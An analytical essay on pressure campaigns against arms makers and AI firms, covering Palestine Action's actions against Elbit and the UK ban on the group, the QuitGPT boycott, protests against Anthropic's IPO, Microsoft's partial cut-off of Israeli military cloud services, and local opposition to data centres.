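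## Palestine Action and the British business of Elbit Systems

Elbit Systems is Israel's largest arms manufacturer. Its British subsidiary, Elbit Systems UK, sells to the British armed forces and owns companies that make equipment including drone engines and targeting systems. Huda Ammori and the climate activist Richard Barnard founded Palestine Action in 2020 to shut the British business down, according to RNZ (2026). That business was much harder to cut off from funding than Huntingdon had been, because governments bought most of its products and its Israeli parent could cover its losses. The parent's revenue grew from about $4.7 billion in 2020 to $6.8 billion in 2024.

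According to the High Court in *R(Ammori) v SSHD* (2026), Elbit had 16 sites in Britain, and police had counted 385 direct actions by Palestine Action since 2020. Activists also targeted banks, insurers, landlords and anyone else they thought enabled Elbit's business. The court understood "stopping Elbit" to include preventing any other business in Britain from helping Elbit's parent company.

SHAC had kept its open organisation apart from the underground, at least in public. Palestine Action published a manual encouraging secret cells, but it also claimed responsibility for break-ins and posted film of them. Some volunteers signed up as "high level arrestables", people who expected to be caught.

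### Landlords, a bank and insurers

Palestine Action claimed several victories in its campaign against Elbit's sites and partners. In January 2022 Elbit sold the power-electronics business at its Ferranti factory in Oldham to the British company TT Electronics for £9 million. Activists had repeatedly occupied and damaged the factory. TT said the deal would add to its aerospace and defence work. The main evidence that protest caused the sale is its timing, and companies often sell small divisions for other reasons. Later that year Elbit left its London office on Kingsway. Activists had attacked the building and the offices of Jones Lang LaSalle, a property company they linked to the building. Protest probably had more to do with this move, because such attacks also affect the landlord and other tenants, but a company can easily find another office.

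The evidence is somewhat better for Elite KL, a maker of vehicle cooling systems in Tamworth that Elbit sold in early 2024. Palestine Action said the new owner would stop working for Elbit, and pointed to accounts in which Elite KL listed security among the costs behind a steep fall in profit. In September 2025 The Guardian reported that Elbit's site at Aztec West, near Bristol, appeared to have closed, although the lease ran until 2029. Elbit gave no explanation. Years of protest outside could be one reason, and the newer site Elbit had recently opened nearby, at Filton, could be another.

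The group also said that the recruiter iO Associates and the freight company Kuehne+Nagel had stopped working for Elbit. Both may well have met the exit condition, since Elbit can't have been a large customer of either. But other firms also recruit engineers and move freight, so Elbit could probably replace them.

Barclays had a more distant connection to Elbit. It served defence companies, and filings listed it as a holder of Elbit shares. In June 2024 activists smashed windows at about 20 of its branches or threw paint on them. Barclays said it held such shares only because its clients traded in them, and that it had not itself chosen to invest in Elbit. Later that year the holding disappeared from the filings, and Palestine Action announced that the bank had divested. If Barclays's account was accurate, a client's trade could explain the change. Whoever sold the shares, someone else bought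 them, and the sale took no money from Elbit.

Pressure on insurers could have had more effect, because British employers must insure themselves against injuries to their staff, and a company that no insurer will cover cannot lawfully employ anyone. But when Huntingdon had trouble with its insurance, the government provided the cover, and ministers would have had at least as much reason to do so for a supplier to the army. Elbit still had property insurance in August 2024, when a raid caused damage for which insurers paid £1.175 million. That October, activists attacked offices of Allianz, which they said insured Elbit.

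### Elbit's accounts and contracts

Elbit Systems UK made an operating loss of £4.7 million in 2024, after a profit of £3.8 million in 2023. Protest may have contributed through security costs and lost working time, but contracts probably mattered more than protest. The £8.5 million swing is about seven times the insured damage from the most destructive raid, which insurers paid for.

In 2021 the company won a contract worth about £100 million to supply targeting equipment to the British Army. Late in 2022 Palestine Action announced that the Ministry of Defence had ended two other Elbit contracts, together worth about £280 million. The reported reason was the ministry's standards for operational sovereignty, meaning its freedom to act without depending on another country. The ministry would have that reason to avoid a foreign-owned supplier even without protests. In 2025 Elbit was still competing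 for an Army training contract worth about £2 billion, which it would have been unlikely to seek if its parent company planned to leave Britain.

The campaign probably raised Elbit's costs and may have hastened the loss of a few sites, but it did not close the company. The British government could have closed it far more easily than any bank or insurer could, by refusing export licences and contracts. Palestine Action knew this, and part of its strategy was to make the government act against Elbit, but the government acted against the group instead.

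### Jury trials and the Filton raid

At first, prosecutors relied on ordinary criminal law, with mixed results. In December 2023 a London jury trying eight activists, including both founders, acquitted on some charges and could not agree on others. A Scottish court jailed activists for a 2022 attack on a Glasgow factory owned by the French arms company Thales. In a statement that the High Court reproduced, the Home Secretary said the attack caused more than £1 million in damage, including to submarine parts.

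On 6 August 2024 activists broke into Elbit's research and manufacturing site at Filton and spent more than 20 minutes destroying equipment. One of them, Samuel Corner, hit a police sergeant on the back with a sledgehammer while she was on her knees arresting someone else (Johnson 2026, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Johnson*).

The first Filton trial ended in early February 2026. The jury acquitted six defendants of aggravated burglary, and prosecutors announced a retrial on other charges, Al Manassa reported. The jurors had not agreed on criminal damage or on the injury to the sergeant. In May a second jury convicted four of the six of criminal damage. It also convicted one of them, Corner, of inflicting grievous bodily harm.

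Prosecutors had not charged anyone with a terrorism offence, but English law requires a judge to increase the sentence for some ordinary crimes if they have a "terrorist connection". Johnson (2026), in *R v Head and others*, applied a three-part test for this connection. The crime must involve serious damage to property or one of four other harms, such as endangering life. Its purpose must be to influence a government or to intimidate the public or a section of it, and it must advance a political or ideological cause.

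The defence argued that damage to property could count only if it put people at risk. Johnson rejected this because the statute lists danger to life and risks to health as separate alternatives. He also rejected one of the prosecution's arguments, holding that destroying weapons to keep them from Israel's army is different from trying to influence Israel's government. But he was sure that the defendants wanted to influence the British government and to intimidate people who worked for Elbit "and other linked businesses". He decided that those people were numerous enough to be a section of the public.

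Under Johnson's reading, serious property damage meant to frighten suppliers can be terrorism even if nobody is hurt and the campaigners only want a caterer or an insurer to drop a client, provided that they act for a political cause. The government lawyer who spoke to Mills about SHAC had thought an ideological motive hard to prove, but Johnson inferred one from the defendants' statements about the war in Gaza and British arms exports.

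Charlotte Head and Leona Kamio were each sentenced to six years in prison and Fatema Rajwani to five years and eight months, with 45 days deducted from each of the three sentences. Corner received eight years and eight months for his two offences. All four must also give information about themselves to the police for 15 years, according to the advocacy group CAGE's *Under-fire judge live-streams ruling in “show trial” of Filton 25* (2026). The Bristol Cable (2026) called this the first known case in Britain of a terrorist connection increasing a sentence for criminal damage.

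The terrorist connection added less than two years and was not the main reason the sentences were long. Johnson started at five years, above the guideline's usual maximum of four, because he considered both the planning and the harm exceptional. He then added two years for all the aggravating factors together, including the terrorist connection, the trespass and the force used to break in, before reducing the total for good character. CAGE objected that the defendants had never faced terrorism charges, and the jury did not know that the judge might find a terrorist connection. The defendants themselves had asked him to keep his provisional ruling out of the news because they feared it would prejudice jurors.

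### The ban and the arrests

The Terrorism Act 2000 allows the Home Secretary to ban an organisation that she believes is "concerned in terrorism", if Parliament approves. Officials spent months preparing the case against Palestine Action. The Court of Appeal's *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) records that on 13 March 2025 a group of government experts unanimously supported a ban. On 20 June activists broke into the air base at Brize Norton and damaged two military aircraft with paint. Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, confirmed her decision the same day, and the ban took effect on 5 July.

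The ban made it a crime to belong to the group or invite support for it, with a maximum of 14 years in prison. It's also a crime to express a supportive opinion while reckless about whether listeners will be encouraged to support the group. Anyone who publicly displays something that suggests membership or support can go to prison for up to six months. Raising money for the group falls under separate terrorist-funding offences.

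Thousands of people defied the ban by holding signs that read "I oppose genocide, I support Palestine Action". Common Dreams reported that Amnesty International had counted more than 3,300 arrests in the ban's first year, over 2,000 of them just for holding such signs. By June 2026 more than 700 cases were waiting in the courts of England and Wales, according to the Court of Appeal's *Ammori v SSHD* (2026). The ban had not ended public support for the group by then, though its effect on secret cells is harder to observe.

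### What the courts decided

Ammori challenged the ban, and on 13 February 2026 three High Court judges ruled it unlawful. The High Court's summary of the ruling, *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), gives two reasons. First, Cooper had counted the extra police powers as an argument for the ban, although the judges read her own published policy as not allowing that. Second, the ban was disproportionate, because very few of the group's actions amounted to terrorism, ordinary criminal law could deal with the rest, and the ban seriously restricted peaceful speech.

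The judges described Palestine Action as an organisation that promoted its cause through crime, and did not accept that it practised civil disobedience. They left the ban in force while the government prepared an appeal. London's police said they would gather evidence at protests instead of making arrests, according to The National's *UK's Palestine Action ban is unlawful, High Court rules* (2026).

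On 15 June five Court of Appeal judges unanimously reversed the decision. They held that the policy did not stop a Home Secretary from considering how useful a ban would be, and that courts should give ministers wide latitude in judging risks to national security. They thought the High Court had given too little weight to the growing seriousness of the attacks. The judges wrote that the campaign aimed to close a lawful business "by intimidation, not persuasion". They accepted that the ban would have a "chilling effect" on supporters of the Palestinian cause who fear breaking the law by accident, but decided that the threat outweighed it.

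The two courts reached opposite results but disagreed about less than that suggests. Kosmin (2026), one of the government's barristers, points out that Ammori had not disputed in either court that the group was "concerned in terrorism". The courts had to decide whether a few terrorist acts justified banning the whole organisation, and how far to defer to a minister's view on that.

Ammori then appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case on 4 and 5 November 2026 and reserved judgment. The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reported that police arrested 27 people outside the court on the first day. The court had not ruled by early December, so the ban remained in force. A separate challenge had begun in Scotland.

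### The arguments for and against the ban

The government bases its case on damage, injury and the risk of worse. It counts three attacks as terrorism: on Thales in 2022, on the Elbit subsidiary Instro Precision in Kent in June 2024, and at Filton. It also argues that the targets included companies that supply Ukraine and NATO, and that the group's secret cells made its members hard to catch. Its barrister, Sir James Eadie, told the Supreme Court that serious damage to property can be terrorism without any violence or intent to endanger life. Two Jewish organisations added that activists had attacked Jewish charities and Jewish-owned businesses. In May 2025 Palestine Action had claimed responsibility for an attack on a Jewish-owned business in London, where someone painted "drop Elbit". A group of Jewish organisations on the other side called the claim that activists had targeted the Jewish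 community a "fundamental fallacy".

Critics answer that terrorism law should not cover this kind of protest, even when it is criminal. Ammori's barrister stressed that the authorities had classed only three of 385 actions as terrorism. Amnesty International (2026) argued that a minister can't use "the nuclear option simply because it makes policing easier". Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism law, has called the test of serious damage to property "clearly very wide". Green adds, in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, that the Court of Appeal has now given ministers broad powers under this broad law.

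The 1 per cent figure is a poor measure of danger, since a trespass and the Filton raid each count as one action. It is more relevant to speech, because the ban applies equally to a supporter who approves only of the other 382 actions. The Filton case supports the critics in one respect, because activists who committed their crimes before the ban still received long sentences without it. But punishing them took two trials and almost two years, and Johnson found that none of the four had organised the raid. The government can reasonably say that it needed some way to reach the organisers and the money. It has a weaker case for arresting people who hold placards but neither organise nor fund the raids.

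Campaigners may still demonstrate against Elbit or ask a bank to drop it, but not in Palestine Action's name. The Court of Appeal relied on their continued freedom to demonstrate when it upheld the ban on the group.

The authorities took about as long to act against Palestine Action as against SHAC, but used a very different kind of law. The ban came five years after the group's founding, while the 2005 Act came into force less than six years after SHAC's campaign began. That Act and the blackmail prosecutions punished what activists did or threatened, and praising SHAC remained legal. The ban on Palestine Action made supporting the group a crime, and most of the people arrested under it had not damaged anything. Ministers could instead have tried to use section 149 of the 2005 Act to extend its offences to arms companies. That could have protected Elbit's landlords and insurers without making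 it a crime to hold a sign supporting the group, although it would not have let police seize the group's money.

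## The ChatGPT boycott and the attempt to stop Anthropic's share sale

Two campaigns in 2026 put pressure on AI developers through their sources of money. QuitGPT urged customers of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to boycott the company. In the autumn, a coalition of climate, community and financial-reform groups asked banks and investors not to take part in Anthropic's first sale of shares.

### Why people quit ChatGPT

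QuitGPT began early in the year with two grievances. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports President Trump. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was also using a tool built on an OpenAI model to screen job applicants.

The boycott gained a third grievance on 27 February, when OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Hours earlier, the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, which would not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

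The organisers asked people to cancel their subscriptions, stop using ChatGPT and spread the word. It was less obvious what OpenAI could do to end the boycott. It could rewrite a contract or refuse to supply the immigration agency, but it could not take back money that Brockman had given away personally.

### What the 2.5 million people did

In February, MIT Technology Review reported that about 17,000 people had signed up on the campaign's website. In March, after the Pentagon deal, the organisers put the total at over 2.5 million. That total included people who cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using ChatGPT or shared the campaign on social media, so some of them could have never paid OpenAI.

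OpenAI said at the end of February that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers. If all 2.5 million people had been users and had left, OpenAI would have lost about 0.3 per cent of its users. If they had all cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, it would have lost 5 per cent of its subscribers and $50 million a month, or 2.5 per cent of the roughly $2 billion in monthly revenue it reported in March. The real loss was probably much smaller.

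App data give better evidence that people left, because nobody had to report their own behaviour. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent on 28 February from the day before. The day-to-day change in the previous month had averaged 9 per cent, so the Pentagon deal is the obvious explanation. But the estimate covers a single day and doesn't show how many people uninstalled the app. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT through its website.

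At the end of March, OpenAI again reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers. These figures are rounded enough that they could hide the loss of a million users, but not a mass departure. In November, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The boycott clearly did not stop OpenAI from growing, though it might have slowed that growth slightly.

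### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI did change the Pentagon contract. On 2 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was adding a clause against intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. He admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

The boycott probably contributed to this, but it was not the only pressure on OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees had publicly backed the limits Anthropic wanted, and the press was critical. The change came three days after the announcement, too soon for cancelled subscriptions to have hurt OpenAI's income much, so Altman was more likely worried about the company's reputation and its staff. OpenAI kept the contract, and the new clause did not address Brockman's donation or immigration enforcement.

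Many of the people who left seem to have gone to Anthropic. Sensor Tower estimated that US downloads of Claude rose by 51 per cent on 28 February, and Claude reached the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. Switching to Claude let people who objected to the Pentagon deal reward the company that had refused the Pentagon's terms, but for anyone who wanted to slow down AI development, it only moved money from one frontier developer to another.

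Some activists later opposed both companies. Kenny Moll, who was affiliated with QuitGPT, spoke at the November protest against Anthropic's share sale, as Hendrix (2026) reported in *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*.

### How a first share sale works

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The company hires underwriting banks, which help it prepare a prospectus, the legal document that describes the business and its risks. The banks then ask large investors, such as pension funds and asset managers, how many shares they would buy and at what price. Shortly before trading starts, the company and the banks agree on a price. The banks typically buy the shares for slightly less, resell them at once, and keep the difference as their fee. Each bank commits to an agreed part of the sale.

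Campaigners can try to stop an IPO by putting pressure on the banks or the investors. Without banks, the company has nobody to organise the sale and guarantee the money. If too few investors want the shares, the company has to lower the price or wait. But the company can replace a bank that leaves, and the banks can offer shares that one investor turns down to another.

Anthropic had chosen its main banks by early June. PYMNTS's *Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs Land Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were leading the sale and that JPMorgan was also involved. Anthropic's opponents didn't address their petition to the banks until the autumn, after the banks had spent months preparing the sale.

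### The petition to the banks

Six organisations sponsored the petition, Action Network's *STOP Funding All AI IPOs & NO AI Bailouts*: Americans for Financial Reform, the American Association of University Professors, Climate Defenders, the Action Center on Race and the Economy, Stop Funding Billionaires and #TeslaTakedown, which grew out of protests against Elon Musk's car company. They addressed it to Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, David Solomon of Goldman Sachs, the heads of any other banks working on the sale, and the asset managers and public officials who look after workers' retirement savings.

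The sponsors wanted banks and investors to boycott the Anthropic sale, pause all investment in AI and data centres, and promise not to use taxpayers' or retirement money to bail out AI companies. A bank could meet the first demand by giving up one client for one transaction, but the second would have meant turning away an entire industry. Because a bank that dropped Anthropic would still have faced the second demand, it had a reason not to start making concessions. Baron and Diermeier described this hold-up problem.

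Stop Funding Billionaires had already tried a similar approach with SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, which went public in June. A little over 20 people protested outside JPMorgan's office, and the bank declined to comment, according to the Miami Herald.

### The lobby and the stock exchange

The best-documented protests against the Anthropic sale took place at the company's offices and at the stock exchange rather than at the banks. On 9 November, members of Climate Defenders, New York Communities for Change and Planet Over Profit entered the lobby of Anthropic's New York office. Pak counted about a dozen people inside and one or two dozen outside (*Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC*, 2026). Police arrived after about 15 minutes, told everyone to leave, and arrested five people who remained behind a banner reading "Block the IPO".

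The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. While Amodei and other Anthropic executives celebrated inside the exchange's building in Times Square, several dozen people rallied outside. Four of them then sat down in front of the entrance, and police arrested them, as Pak also reported in *Protestors against Anthropic IPO arrested after rally in Times Square* (2026).

More than 100 people demonstrated that day outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026). Police arrested four for blocking the doors, including Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the group Stop AI. An officer said all four would get a ticket and a court date before being released.

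Police arrested at least 13 people over the three protests. All of them had blocked or occupied an entrance, and none of these reports mentions threats or damage. In 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed the listing of Huntingdon's parent company minutes before trading was due to start, apparently for fear of SHAC. Nasdaq had much less to fear from a small sit-in, and Anthropic's listing went ahead.

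### What the protesters wanted

The organisers in New York talked most about pensions. James Inniss of New York Communities for Change told the crowd that Anthropic was a threat "not Terminator-Skynet-style, even though that might be true, but pension fund-style". He called AI a worse bubble than the American housing market before the 2008 crash.

Other speakers had different concerns. A member of ACT UP, a group founded to campaign on AIDS, talked about hospitals replacing staff with AI. Moll spoke about the environment, surveillance and AI companies' work for governments. Aber Kawas, a newly elected state senator, said that Anthropic's AI had played a part in the killing of schoolchildren in the war with Iran, though public evidence has not established this. Bryce Rogers, of a group called Resisting Automated Disempowerment, objected that the sale was going ahead while people knew too little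 about the risks of Anthropic's technology. He wanted more regulation and transparency.

The protesters in San Francisco mainly feared that AI would escape human control. They called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train better AI systems. They could cite Anthropic's prospectus, which warned that advanced AI might "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) reported on another petition against the sale and on critics who said that Anthropic had broken its promises about regulation.

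The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026) made a narrower demand. It argued that a company that discloses a risk of catastrophe should not sell shares until a public authority can assess the risk or stop the company from deploying its AI.

These concerns did not lead to one shared demand. Inniss feared that Anthropic would fail and people would lose their savings, while the protesters in San Francisco feared that it would build something nobody could control. Delaying the sale until Congress passed a safety law might have satisfied the opinion writer, but it would not have changed how hospitals use AI. A ban on recursive self-improvement would still allow data centres to use as much water as before.

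"Stop the IPO" was a slogan that all these groups could use, and it probably made the coalition larger. But stopping the sale would not by itself have met most of their demands. Anthropic was already a large private company and could have kept building AI with money from private investors and customers. An activist arrested at Nasdaq gave Futurism a demand that went well beyond the sale: "freeze reckless AI development and don't bail out Big Tech" (Wilkins, 2026, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*).

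### Would the sale put pensions at risk?

The argument about pensions depends on index funds, which hold the shares that make up a stock-market index. If the index includes Anthropic, the fund normally has to buy its shares, even if the fund's manager thinks they are overpriced.

Levine, DiNapoli and Frost confirm in *Letter to SpaceX re* that virtually all public pension funds have a lot of money invested in this way. They look after the pension funds of New York City, New York State and California's public employees, and wrote the letter before SpaceX's share sale. Americans for Financial Reform, one of the petition's sponsors, says that Nasdaq and two other index providers then changed their rules so that SpaceX could join their main indexes quickly.

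Stop Funding Billionaires feared the same would happen with Anthropic. Early investors and insiders could sell their shares at a high price, and the index funds that bought them would lose money if the price later fell.

The concern is reasonable, but some organisers overstated it. Planet Over Profit's *STOP TECH OLIGARCHS*, the call to the Nasdaq protest, told supporters that retirement funds "will be forced to invest in the IPO". Index funds usually buy a new share in the market after it joins the index, so they did not have to take part in the sale itself. The call also said Anthropic wanted to raise trillions of dollars, many times what the sale raised.

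The direct risk to a pension is also limited. If a fund has 1 per cent of its money in Anthropic and the shares lose half their value, the fund loses 0.5 per cent. A collapse of the whole AI industry would do far more damage, but blocking one IPO would not protect pension funds from that, because they already own shares in many other companies that depend on AI.

Index funds also made a boycott harder. A pension official could refuse to buy in the IPO and still end up owning the shares through an index fund soon after. Other investors knew that index funds might soon have to buy, which gave them one more reason to want shares at the offer price. Slower admission to the indexes would have resolved much of the pension groups' complaint, but that decision belonged to the index providers, not the banks or Anthropic.

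### New York City's comptroller asks for a pause

The most powerful person to ask for a delay was Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, who oversees its pension funds. In mid-October he wrote to Amodei about safety and security, according to Digital Journal's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026). Levine wanted Anthropic to pause the sale until it had dealt with the risks it had itself described. He warned that a catastrophic accident after the sale could badly hurt the share price.

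*纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reported that the city's funds held $330 billion at the end of August. But they had less than $10 million invested in Anthropic through private markets, according to *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, from another Chinese site, 华尔街见闻. Levine therefore had little to gain by threatening to sell. His influence came mainly from the shares the funds might buy, and even those purchases would have been small compared with the offering. If the funds had planned to put 1 per cent of their money into the sale, a refusal would have removed $3.3 billion of demand, equal to about 4 per cent of the offering.

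Anthropic did not pause the sale. On 15 October it announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would get the same access to its systems as an employee. This addressed part of Levine's concerns, but his letter probably did not cause the decision, because Amodei had already proposed in September that leading AI companies should let in outside auditors.

In early November Levine repeated his warning and added a complaint about weak shareholder rights, which the Emirati newspaper البيان covered in *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026). Levine and the protesters both wanted the sale delayed, but he was acting as an investor who might own the shares and did not ask for a freeze on AI.

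### The sale and the banks' fees

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. The offering raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest IPO in history, according to Chittum (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece*. The shares rose 17 per cent on the first day. The company was worth $1.27 trillion at the close, which implies a value of about $1.1 trillion at the offer price.

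Before the sale, Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reported that the sale could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Common Dreams' *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’* (2026) still used that figure in its headline on the day of the sale. The final value was well below that, but there is no sign that the campaign was the reason. If the protests had frightened investors, the shares would probably not have risen so sharply on the first day.

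All three banks named in the petition took part. Chittum used the prospectus to work out what the main banks earned:

| Bank | Share of the offering | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 20.5% | $113 million |
| Morgan Stanley | 20.5% | $113 million |
| JPMorgan | 10% | about $55 million |
| Citigroup | 10% | about $55 million |
| Bank of America | 3% | about $16.5 million |

The fees totalled at least $550 million, about 0.7 per cent of the money raised. That was 30 to 40 times what banks earn from a typical IPO, and any bank that replaced one that withdrew could have expected a share. The five banks in the table were responsible for 64 per cent of the offering, and other banks for the rest.

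No bank is known to have refused to work on the sale for the reasons the campaign gave, and no fund has publicly said that it stayed out because of the petition or the protests. Some funds may have done so quietly, since an investor doesn't have to explain why it did not order shares. If they did, Anthropic easily found other buyers. Investors who bought at $83 and kept their shares until the close together gained about $14 billion. A pension official who had turned down $100 million of the shares would have had to explain to the fund's members why they had missed a one-day gain of $17 million.

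## Pressure on data centres and cloud providers

AI developers rent most of their computing power from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. A large data centre costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, and renting lets a developer train a model without first raising all that money. Cloud companies often rent their data centres too. Michigan Public (2025) quotes the Financial Times on one common arrangement, in which the investment firm Blue Owl sets up a separate company that owns the data centre and leases it to Oracle. Such a company borrows most of the cost and repays its lenders out of the rent. Before it can build, it needs zoning approval and building permits, mostly from local authorities, and a connection to the electricity grid.

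In a campaign against an AI developer, the cloud company would be a secondary target, the owner of the data centre building would be a tertiary one, and the owner's lenders would be a step further away.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

No Azure for Apartheid is a campaign by current and former Microsoft employees who want the company to stop supplying the Israeli military. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service. At first the campaign won no concessions. In October 2024 Microsoft fired two employees who had organised a vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza, and in April 2025 two more lost their jobs after interrupting its fiftieth-anniversary celebration. In May the company said a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

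On 6 August 2025, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, was using Azure to store vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by an outside law firm and said that its standard terms prohibited this kind of use. Protesters then set up camp on the company's campus near Seattle, where police arrested 18 people on 20 August. The following week, police arrested seven people who had occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired four employees over the two protests.

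On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had cut off some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he said the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

The order of events suggests that the newspaper investigation mattered most. Microsoft had reviewed its conduct after months of protest and cleared itself, but it opened a new review nine days after the article appeared. The camp and the sit-in came after that review began, so they can't have caused it, though they may have made it harder for Microsoft to end it with another denial. Smith thanked The Guardian and did not mention the protests, but this is only weak evidence that they didn't matter, because few executives would credit people who had just occupied their office. Smith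 also addressed the message to employees and acknowledged that many of them cared about the subject, so staff opinion probably added to the pressure on Microsoft to change the account.

The journalists also supplied information that protesters could not. Microsoft does not read its customers' files in such an investigation, and Smith said the newspaper's sources had information that the company could not access. The reporters also used leaked Microsoft documents, so some employees may have had more influence by leaking than others had by protesting.

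The alleged breach of its terms also made it easier for Microsoft to act. The banks that lent to Dakota Access had contracts to honour, and Siemens feared a reputation for abandoning customers, but Microsoft could tell other customers that it was only enforcing a rule that already applied to all of them. It could also cut off a few services and keep the rest of the account, which a bank cannot easily do with a single loan. Smith said the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. The campaign achieved only a small part of the complete break it had wanted.

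The practical effect was smaller still. The Guardian later reported, in an article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that Unit 8200 seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced the cut-off. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, which would mean it had a replacement provider in mind before it lost the old one. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented.

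### Counting the blocked data centres

Residents who oppose data centres have had a much larger effect on the supply of computing power. Most of them object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise or lost countryside, and they press the local officials who decide on permits. Microsoft named "community opposition, local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent" as risks in an October 2025 securities filing, according to GlobeSt (2026).

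Three trackers count the results in different ways. Data Center Watch, run by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, searches local news, government filings, petitions and social media. It calls a project "blocked" if the authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws because of opposition, and "delayed" if opposition upsets the timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. The 2025 total in Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* includes only projects whose value is public, and Fortune (2026) reports that there were 48 of these. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports the highest quarterly total so far, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports lower figures for the second quarter.

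The data service Heatmap Pro surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media, and counts investment that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition, excluding delays. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) calls its total a likely undercount, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their cost. Relae, a climate-services company formerly called Carbon Direct, counted 16 projects stopped by opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted in that quarter at $64 billion.

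| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | At least $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January to September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | At least $260 billion |
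| Heatmap Pro | July to September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Heatmap's total for the same three months is twice Relae's, so the dollar figures are rough. But both trackers found that cancellations were rising, and Heatmap found that developers had cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026.

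It is harder to estimate how much computing power the industry lost as a result. Heatmap compares its $260 billion with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies were expected to spend on data centres and AI in 2026. Developers would have spent the $260 billion over several years, and some of the projects would probably have failed anyway for lack of power, money or a tenant, so the comparison does not show that opposition stopped about a quarter of the building. Data Center Watch itself warns against blaming delays on opposition alone, and the consultancy Exponent (2025) pointed out that many were caused by the permitting process or a change in regulation.

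Some blocked projects also come back. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counted $18 billion of blocked projects, of which $14 billion was a single Arizona project by the developer Tract. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 after residents fought the rezoning. In August it announced a similar project in the same area, this time with the mayor's support. Under the tracker's rules, the second proposal is a new project, so the first stays listed as blocked.

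Meanwhile, data centre construction reached a record. In the first half of 2026, capacity in the main American markets rose to 10.9 gigawatts, of which only 1.4 per cent was vacant, according to the property company CBRE (Vincent, 2026).

### Why 500 moratoria delayed so little

Many local governments have also banned data centres or temporarily stopped considering them. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported more than 300 bans and moratoria since 2023, the vast majority from 2026. By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had adopted one, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). The investment newsletter Interconnected, which tracked only moratoria still in force, counted 183 around the start of August, up from 55 in April.

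The election site Ballotpedia found that 46 of the 47 local votes on data centres held by 4 November favoured tighter controls, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

In October, Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported on a comparison of the moratoria with individual projects by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm found that about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres were in areas with a moratorium, but only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. It expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. Most moratoria were unlikely to delay a project because they covered the wrong site, began after the permit was granted or would expire before the developer needed one.

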